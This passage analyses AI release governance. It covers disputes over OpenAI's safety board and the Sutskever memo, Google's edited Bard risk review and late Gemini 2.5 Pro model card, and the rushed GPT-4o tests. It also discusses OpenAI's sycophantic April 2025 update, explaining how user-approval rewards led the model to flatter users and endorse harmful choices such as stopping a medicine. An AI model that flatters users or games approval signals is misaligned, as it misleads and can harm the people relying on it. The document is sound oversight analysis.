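The mismatch has other possible explanations. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, Kwon may have given a tentative view that he later withdrew, or the source may have been another lawyer. When OpenAI's counsel, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever, she asked if he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel at the time. Sutskever did not remember. If Kwon had moved to another job, his opinion might have differed from the legal department's.

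Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety board review was also a real question for a lawyer. The board reviewed models above certain capability thresholds, and GPT-4 Turbo was a changed version of a model it had already reviewed. Someone could have argued in good faith that another review was unnecessary, or that it was needed because changes in training may alter a model's behaviour even when its general abilities stay about the same. A short written opinion from the legal department would have shown which argument it accepted, and Murati would not have needed to compare two men's recollections.

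Murati's account also needs some care because she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and testified that Altman had undermined her as technology chief and had sometimes deceived her and others. But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. This makes it less likely that she was simply an opponent looking for grievances.

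News reports of testimony can also be wrong. Two reports on the same recorded deposition disagree about whom Murati accused of "creating chaos" among top executives. Khaleej Times reported that it was Altman, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that it was Musk. Altman is much more likely, since Murati had been describing how he told one person one thing and another person the opposite.

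According to Murati, the safety board did review GPT-4 Turbo. The episode did not cause a defect to be released, and the review went ahead because she did not accept a second-hand report of legal advice. A less senior or busier colleague might have been unable to ask Kwon, or might have thought it disloyal to check the chief executive's claim.

### Sutskever's memo

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the GPT-4 Turbo matter in a 52-page memo about Altman. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against each other. Sutskever had by then been thinking about his concerns for about a year, and had discussed them with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They had asked him to collect supporting screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo.

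Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said he had worried that it would leak. He had not sent it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He believed the directors should dismiss Altman.

One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the safety board). Sutskever, a senior colleague of Murati's, had recorded her complaint within months of the events, but under questioning by Eddy he said that all the screenshots in the section had come from Murati. The section therefore gives her account less independent support than it may first appear to. Sutskever also said that he had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

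Sutskever also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he had thought he did. Eddy asked whether Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters. He did not withdraw the accusation, but he conceded that he could not have confirmed it.

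The memo is therefore not independent evidence of what happened over GPT-4 Turbo. A director who heard the story from Murati and then read it in Sutskever's memo would have received one person's account twice. The memo does show that Murati's complaint existed in 2023, long before the lawsuit, and that she had messages to support at least part of it. Those original messages are better evidence than the heading Sutskever wrote above them.

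Sutskever had relied on Murati for other claims too. He wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the investment firm Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and told Sutskever, who did not check it with Lightcap. Sutskever also repeated Murati's claim that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had essentially been fired from an earlier job, and it did not occur to him to ask Brockman. He testified that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

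Sutskever's wish for secrecy made his memo harder to check. A call to Kwon or Lightcap could have confirmed or corrected a section of it, but might also have alerted Altman. Sutskever had reason to avoid that if he was right that Altman would end the discussions. A formal channel to the directors, with someone other than Altman in charge of an inquiry, might have let them interview Kwon without relying on Murati's friends or enemies. Without one, the directors had to decide how much to trust a memo that Sutskever had deliberately kept from the people best able to challenge it.

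Although the memo was sent in a disappearing email, it became Exhibit 19 in Sutskever's deposition, and lawyers questioned him about it page by page. He had also written a second memo, critical of Brockman, and testified that his own lawyers had a copy. Whether outsiders can read a decision record years later may depend on whether someone happened to save a copy, which is a poor way to preserve evidence about safety.

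### The dismissal and the WilmerHale review

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not publish an account of the three episodes. After staff protested and investors applied pressure, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had opposed him left.

McCauley later testified that the directors' job was to oversee the company, but that they lacked a "high degree of confidence" that the information they received allowed informed decisions. TechCrunch described the India test as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. Toner had said much the same as McCauley in a 2024 interview, though not under oath. The four directors who dismissed Altman had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", she said (Fortune, 2024). According to Toner, the directors had taken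 so long to act because Altman always had an innocuous explanation for each problem.

Oversight becomes very difficult if a board stops believing the chief executive. Directors cannot read every test result, so they need him to tell them when a review is incomplete or a partner has broken the rules. Without that trust, even accurate reports lose much of their usefulness, because directors must verify each one or guess.

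Their distrust had other causes. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her. The quarrel over the paper may have coloured later memories of the safety board, but it would not explain Toner's request for documents in 2022, which came first.

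OpenAI has answered the former directors mainly with a review by the law firm WilmerHale, commissioned after Altman's return. The company published a summary on 8 March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

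The finding about product safety and the testimony about the safety board can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Campbell did not consider the Indian model very dangerous. Toner and McCauley complained mainly that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety procedures. A director can lose confidence in a chief executive over a false report of an approval without believing that the unapproved feature would hurt anyone. OpenAI published only a summary, which does not include what WilmerHale concluded about the three episodes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers examined the safety board's records and found an innocent explanation.

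Sutskever agreed with part of the criticism of the directors. He testified that the process before the dismissal had been rushed, which he attributed to their inexperience in board matters.

Altman has defended his honesty in general terms. At the trial, Musk's lawyers confronted him with the testimony of Murati, Toner and Sutskever, and he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. AI Directory reported that a month earlier, after *The New Yorker*'s investigation, he had published a blog post acknowledging mistakes, including a tendency to avoid conflict during the dispute with the directors. Neither remark addresses what he told the directors about the GPT-4 features, when he learned of the India test, or which lawyer he had in mind when he spoke to Murati.

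### The verdict

A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had sought $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI had argued throughout that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor.

The verdict does not show whether Altman told the truth about the safety board. Musk's suit concerned OpenAI's change from a charitable research organisation into a business, and jurors could have rejected his claims whether or not they believed Murati. The lawyers used the safety board mostly as evidence about Altman's character, so they had little need to establish exactly what it had approved and when. Settling that would require comparing the board's dated decisions on the GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo with whatever the legal department had put in writing.

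## Google's edited risk assessment for Bard and its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2023 Google released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, after a manager had reportedly changed her reviewers' written assessment of its risks. Two years later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, about three weeks before publishing a model card. While people at OpenAI disagreed about what Altman had told them, the questions about Google concern documents, and most of the documents that could answer those questions are still inside the company.

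### What reportedly changed in the Bard assessment

Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", according to a Bloomberg investigation that Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February someone wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts badly wrong.

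Many people inside Google therefore knew about the defects. But a popular post is not escalation, because nobody with authority over the launch has to read it or reply.

Google's responsible innovation group, directed by Jen Gennai, was responsible for upholding the company's AI principles and handled the formal review of Bard. In March, two reviewers who worked under Gennai wrote a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told this to the New York Times, whose report Business Insider summarised in *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). The Times's sources also said that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

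The first change is easy to picture, but the second is hard to assess because Business Insider does not quote any of the risks as they stood before or after the edit. Bloomberg's account differs slightly. Its sources said that Gennai "overruled" the evaluation, which she could have done without changing the text. Bloomberg drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, but it attributed this claim to people familiar with the matter, who may be the same people who spoke to the Times.

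Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She told Bloomberg and Business Insider that she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and then escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. That group approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give opinions on whether to proceed.

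All of this is consistent with the report that she removed the recommendation, and her remark about the reviewers' role would explain why she did. The accounts conflict over whether she softened the risks, but both could be right. Suppose that reviewers list ten risks, call three of them severe and advise against launching. Their manager adds four risks, changes "severe" to "significant" and deletes the advice. Her claim that she lengthened the list and the reviewers' claim that she played it down would both be true. Some edits may also be improvements. If the reviewers had wrongly assumed that Bard would launch without disclaimers, a manager who knew better should have corrected them.

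The reviewers' advice showed how serious the people who had studied Bard most closely thought its risks were when taken together. Someone who reads only a list of fourteen risks cannot tell whether its writers were mildly concerned or thought the launch was a mistake. There is a reasonable case for leaving such advice out of a risk assessment, since reviewers are there to find and describe risks, and leaders, who know about planned safeguards and other considerations, decide which risks to accept. But the leaders could have quickly read the recommendation and rejected it.

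Gennai had already prepared her group for compromises. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. In December 2022, after senior leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, she told a meeting that not every category needed a perfect score. Child safety still required 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch, according to Insurance Journal. Openly lowering a standard in advance is better than ignoring it at launch, but Bloomberg did not report who had authorised the lower figure or whether anyone had written it down as a rule.

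Google defended the release. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority, and another representative told Business Insider that people widely recognised how conservatively the company had released Bard. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The leaders may have made a sound decision, but it is unclear whether they knew that two of the company's reviewers had advised against the release.

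### What a version history would settle

Ordinary office software can save each version of a document, with the time and author of every change. If Google has such a history for the Bard assessment, an investigator could compare the reviewers' draft with the version that went to the senior leaders. The comparison would show, within about an hour, whether the recommendation had been removed, which risks Gennai had added, and whether she had weakened the descriptions of the others.

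She would still not know why Gennai made each change or what the leaders heard in conversation. If someone told them at the meeting that two reviewers opposed the launch, deleting the recommendation made little difference. Otherwise, they judged the risks from a softened report, as NASA's headquarters may have done with the shuttle's joints.

A version history is mainly useful after a launch, since few executives look through old drafts the week before. Recorded dissent could help them before the launch. The reviewers would read the final text and add a sentence or two on whether they still stood by it, and executives would receive this note with the assessment. Gennai could have sent the same analysis, explained that the reviewers had no vote, and added that two of them advised against release. However, some reviewers would object routinely to protect themselves in case a launch went badly,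 and leaders would soon stop reading the notes.

Neither measure works if a product is never reviewed. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary at the time, except for Google Cloud's reviews and those in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Workers Bloomberg interviewed also said that safety and ethics staff had been told not to get in the way of the new AI tools. A reviewer who had heard that might well leave the dissent box empty.

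### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives before its model card

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 03-25, in late March 2025 without a model card. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

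The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the date in the model's label. It gave scores for mathematics, coding and other skills, along with a few automated safety results. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". It listed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, among the kinds of evaluation Google used, but gave no results for them.

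Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) relayed a less accurate complaint, that Google had not mentioned its safety framework. The card of 16 April lists tests under that framework, but gives no results for them.

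The card had grown to 17 pages by 9 May. Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes results for weapons, hacking, AI research and deception. Some of these may have appeared a little earlier, because Google mentions correcting one of the charts. The card concludes that the model had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The model came closest in hacking, where the March version solved 4 of 12 hard challenges in a new set of tests and crossed an early-warning threshold that Google sets below the critical level.

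On weapons, even this version covered only Google's internal tests, although outsiders had also tested the model. The omission mattered most for chemical weapons, because Google's staff did not ask the model open-ended questions about them and the outside testers covered chemistry. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted half a page on external tests. The card also omits the dates of the tests.

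Google published the full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in late June, three months after the public first used the model. It confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level.

### Promises without a deadline

Nolan and Kahn described three sets of voluntary commitments that the missing card appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than existing models, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and adversarial test results. That October, the G7 countries drew up a code of conduct in which they asked companies to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be transparent about its risk assessments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the benefit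 justified. It also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in assessing the risks.

Google called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline for publishing, so Google could argue that it was late only by a standard it had never accepted. Critics answer that a report is of little use to people deciding whether to rely on a model if it arrives weeks after they have started using it. The critics' reading seems to fit the purpose of the promises better, though the wording also allows Google's.

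Sixty British lawmakers took up the complaint in August 2025, in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected to the lack of substantive detail about external tests and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). This answered a question the company had left open in April, but the company did not say when the tests took place.

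The lawmakers asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timetable and to name the outside testers and the exact testing dates for each release. They also wanted it to define deployment as when the public can first use a model. Some laws now set deadlines for such reports, but in 2025 a developer could still decide which version of a model counted as released.

### What "experimental" and "preview" change

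In early April, Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release and planned to publish the model card later, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). It then published the first card while the model was still in preview. It planned to publish the detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability. Google also used its release labels inconsistently. The April card called the model a "Preview", but in May Google renamed the same version "Experimental" and called its successor "Preview".

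Google had some reason to delay the report. It replaced the March version on 6 May, and a long report on a model that will last six weeks may be a poor use of testers' time. Releasing a product to fewer people first can also expose defects that internal tests miss. Bloomberg found that some people at Google wanted to release new technology to the public as soon as possible because they thought feedback would improve it faster.

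How much this justifies depends on the kind of defect. If a model gives a wrong answer one time in a hundred, a limited release greatly reduces the total harm because fewer people see the wrong answers. It reduces the risk much less if the model could help with a serious cyberattack, since a single determined user could carry one out. Access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was not very limited, either. Anyone could use it, with some restrictions, through Google's tools for developers and enthusiasts, and Google was offering it widely to American college students.

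By Google's account, it delayed the public report because the model was a preview, but still reviewed the model internally. The April card states that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, its internal governance body, had reviewed data on the model and "made release decisions". Google thus put the launch through its approval process for releases but did not treat it as a full release when it came to publishing the results.

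Senior leaders approved Bard as an "experimental" product with disclaimers, and that label was part of the case for launching it. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of anything called an experiment. A warning label can be a safeguard if it makes people check what a chatbot tells them, but it does not correct bad scuba-diving advice. A review body that counts the label as a safeguard needs some evidence that users pay attention to it.

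### Three explanations for the delay

Bankston suggested that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its safety tests and still had not finished them in mid-April. He also raised the possibility that the tests were done and Google was holding back the results until all its users had the model. A third possibility is that the results existed but had not reached the people who approved the release. Any of the three would explain why the model card was late.

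Google's published wording leaves unclear whether it had the dangerous-capability results before release. In April it wrote that a range of evaluations "were held prior to release", and it listed the dangerous-capability tests among them. Taken literally, this means Google had the results by launch day and withheld them. In the May version of the card, Google dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the dangerous-capability tests to their own section. Google gave no reason for the change. It may have been tidying the card, which now covered two versions of the model, or it may have been correcting an error.

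The May card also describes a method that would have allowed Google to launch first and finish testing later. Google sets its alert thresholds far enough below the critical levels that, if one model stays under an alert, Google assumes no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had therefore made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, and Gemini 2.5 did not reach one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on its safeguards. If this result came in after launch, the council approved the model without a warning it would presumably have wanted.

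According to both cards, the council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments and the assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team carry out to inform release decisions. Neither card mentions whether the council saw the dangerous-capability results. It may well have seen them, and Google may not have thought this worth stating.

The publication date is of little help in working out whether a developer had a test result when it approved a launch. Suppose two developers each publish a worrying cyber result 45 days after launch. At one, the testers finished five days before the launch, and the review body read the result and approved the model with extra monitoring. At the other, the testers finished a month after the launch. The two reports could be identical. To tell the developers apart, an outsider would need to know when the tests ended, when the review body received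 the results and when it made its decision. Google's cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro give none of these dates.

The cards also changed, which makes it harder to reconstruct what the council knew. In both April and May, Google reported automated safety results for the March version as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the first three tests, a minus sign means fewer violations, and for the last two, a plus sign means an improvement.

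| Automated test of the March version | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Safety in several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Safety of answers about images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% |

Google explained that it had computed the May figures with "new and improved evaluations", so the model had not changed. On these tests, the gain in image safety was less than a fifth of the earlier figure, while the gain in text safety was almost double. Revising a measurement is good practice, but anyone who read only the May card might wrongly suppose that the council had seen those numbers when it made its decision in March.

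### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 Argon

Google documented its next major model more fully. In November 2025 it issued both the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and a separate safety document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google promised more information in the card than in earlier ones on training data, distribution and intended uses. Even with these additions, the documents could leave out how Google decided to release the model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis that covers both documents, argues that a reader should be able to follow a card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the residual risk. If a card omits one of these steps, the reader has only a summary of the company's judgement.

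It is harder to tell how promptly Google documented its models in 2026. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated February, without a day. The index on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 3.8 Flash as "Updated 2 September 2026".

For Gemini 4 Argon, the index gives only "Updated 13 October 2026". In both cases, the first card may have appeared on launch day and changed later, or it may have appeared late. The index doesn't show which happened, because it has one column for "published or updated" dates and an update replaces the original publication date.

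Google DeepMind also says on its product page for Argon that the model is its most resilient yet against indirect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It says it monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and stops the model when necessary. The page has no test results for these claims, though it lists a separate post on Argon's safety. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page refers readers to its safety reports for full results and lists the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

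On its product page, Google describes Argon's safeguards under the heading "Strengthening frontier safeguards before broad availability" and offers the model to anyone with a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription. By the lawmakers' definition, Google has deployed a model once paying customers can use it. Google has not explained whether it counts subscriber access as broad availability, or which safeguards were working when subscribers first got access.

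## GPT-4o: one week of safety tests in 2024 and a tester warning in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 after one week of tests for dangerous capabilities, and it remained ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. In April 2025 the company released an update that some of its own testers had misgivings about, then withdrew it within days. Outsiders know more about these two decisions than about Google's approval of Gemini 2.5 Pro, largely because OpenAI published a review of the 2025 decision and called it a mistake.

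### The test week in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then a few months old. The company's leaders had set a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal reprinted, that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date. Testers finished the tests in one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that the company had arranged the party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

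All three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The Post did not report any of them naming a dangerous ability the tests missed, and employees had expected the model to pass. Many employees were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought. Campbell raised a similar objection to the India test, that the model involved was not very dangerous but a later one might be.

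The Post also quoted two former employees, whose remarks are weaker evidence about that week. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had led a different safety team. William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. He had left in February, so he was describing earlier projects.

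A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the time had been "squeezed", but told the Post that a week was enough to complete them. Expecting the time to be short, he had spoken in April to company leaders, including Murati, and they had agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

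OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued. It had also committed to allowing more time in future. The preparedness representative said that after the week of testing, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

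The fallback plan weakens the complaint about the party. OpenAI was going to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found, so planning a celebration did not prove that leaders would ignore a bad result. The plan also made a bad result easier to report, because a tester who found a problem could have asked for a substitute model, whereas Thiokol's engineers could only ask NASA to delay the launch.

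The plan would have worked less well for a puzzling result than for an alarming one. Suppose that on the fifth day the model gave slightly better advice on growing a pathogen than its predecessor had, and biologists needed two more weeks to find out whether the difference mattered. Few people would call that alarming, and nobody could have learned more before the launch. The Post did not report who would have decided what counted as alarming. Even with a full set of results, reviewers may need time to think of the right question to ask about them.

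Information about the shortage of time reached leaders, who had known about it since April, accepted it and made a plan. The public accounts do not show whether anyone formally recorded that a week was enough or, if someone did, whether the employees' complaints reached that person.

In August 2024, Senator Warren's office (2024) published a letter to Altman asking whether OpenAI had changed its reviews since the India test and the GPT-4o launch. The signatories asked for a flowchart of who could veto a release and when someone could overrule them. They also asked how the Deployment Safety Board made decisions, although OpenAI had announced the Safety Advisory Group eight months earlier, so even members of Congress who had followed the company closely were apparently unsure what each body was responsible for.

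Even a month of these tests would probably not have exposed the defect that embarrassed OpenAI a year later, which was in how the model talked to ordinary users. The testers were checking whether the model would help people with weapons and hacking.

### How the 2025 update became sycophantic

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. It was a familiar problem by 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy.

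On 2 May, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering users, the April update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another user wrote on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

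OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch. For each one, staff trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

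An invented example shows how the weight of such a signal can change the model. A user plans to put his savings into the cereal cafe. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

- candid reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*
- flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

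The candid reply scores higher when *w* is below 0.375. At a weight of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and the flattering reply scores 0.58. At 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.66 and the candid reply scores 0.64, so training favours flattery.

Changes that are harmless separately can therefore cause harm together. For example, two teams might each add a signal that rewards agreeable answers and has 20% of the weight. Each team would test only its own change and find that the model still answers candidly, but the model would flatter users once both changes were made.

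OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It said the update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this assessment provisional. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a firmer conclusion, that staff had examined the update's components and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

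### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They called the eventual winner HH. The table combines the two accounts of how HH did in OpenAI's checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
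| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the groups | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and usage | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers, known as "vibe checks" | Whether the model behaved well in practice | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

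OpenAI described only the safety tests as able to block a launch. It had tests for made-up facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Someone at OpenAI therefore probably knew about this gap in testing before the launch.

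OpenAI weighed the update's good scores against a few testers' impressions. It wrote that it had to consider withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it released the update because the users who tried the model had liked it. OpenAI concluded that this was "the wrong call".

In its review, OpenAI admitted that it heard a warning and released the update anyway. It had little to gain from inventing this, so the admission is good evidence that the doubts reached whoever made the decision. But OpenAI attributed the decision only to "we". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but not that he approved it.

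OpenAI had first explained the episode a few days earlier, in a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Someone who read only that post could reasonably have concluded that nobody had noticed anything wrong before the launch.

### How clearly the testers objected

The Times's account of the objection is stronger than OpenAI's. Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

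OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. It also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

These accounts can be reconciled. The Slack channel may have been separate from the written results of the hands-on tests, and "tone and style" may be someone's summary of a complaint about excessive validation. The Times did not report when the team created the channel, though its account mentions the channel before the launch. The messages would show whether anyone had used the word "sycophancy" by 24 April, and whether the person who approved the release was reading them.

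The wording affects what a decision maker can do. An executive who hears that a model feels slightly off may assume that the testers will get used to it. If the testers say instead that it flatters people and prompts them to keep talking, she can ask how often it does this and with whom.

OpenAI's leaders had also been warned from outside the company. In March, Altman and others received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Kwon told the Times that this had put the new behaviour "on our radar". The emails concerned earlier versions of GPT-4o. Together with the testers' comments on HH, they would have given more reason to delay the release, but neither account shows that anyone connected the two.

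### Why user approval was weak evidence

The A/B test's strengths were that it involved actual users and that staff could state the result as a number. But people tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model and a better one would both do well in it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Reviewers start by thinking there is a 20% chance that an update is sycophantic. A good A/B result is 90% likely if it is, and 60% likely if it isn't. When the good result arrives, the chance of sycophancy should rise to about 27%. Expert testers then say that the model feels off, which they do for 70% of sycophantic models and 20% of others. The chance is now

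(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 57%.

On these numbers, the good A/B result should have made the reviewers slightly more suspicious, and the testers' vague remark should have made them much more so. Other numbers would change these results, but a good A/B result could be reassuring about sycophancy only if users liked flattering models less than candid ones, at least during the test.

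The rate at which users returned, which had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025, had a similar weakness. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that OpenAI tracks whether people come back because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But in late 2024, OpenAI's researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not prove that heavy use harms anyone, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it gives a reason to ask why people return before counting it as a success.

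The testers' worry also could not formally block the release. OpenAI's safety framework would have been little help, since OpenAI had just removed persuasion from it and had never listed sycophancy among the catastrophic risks it tracked. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), the revision also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are versions given further training.

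There are good reasons not to give expert testers a veto. They judge partly by taste, as OpenAI acknowledged, and a few people's dislike of a new tone should not decide what hundreds of millions of others can use. Testers may also like a tone that the public dislikes. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

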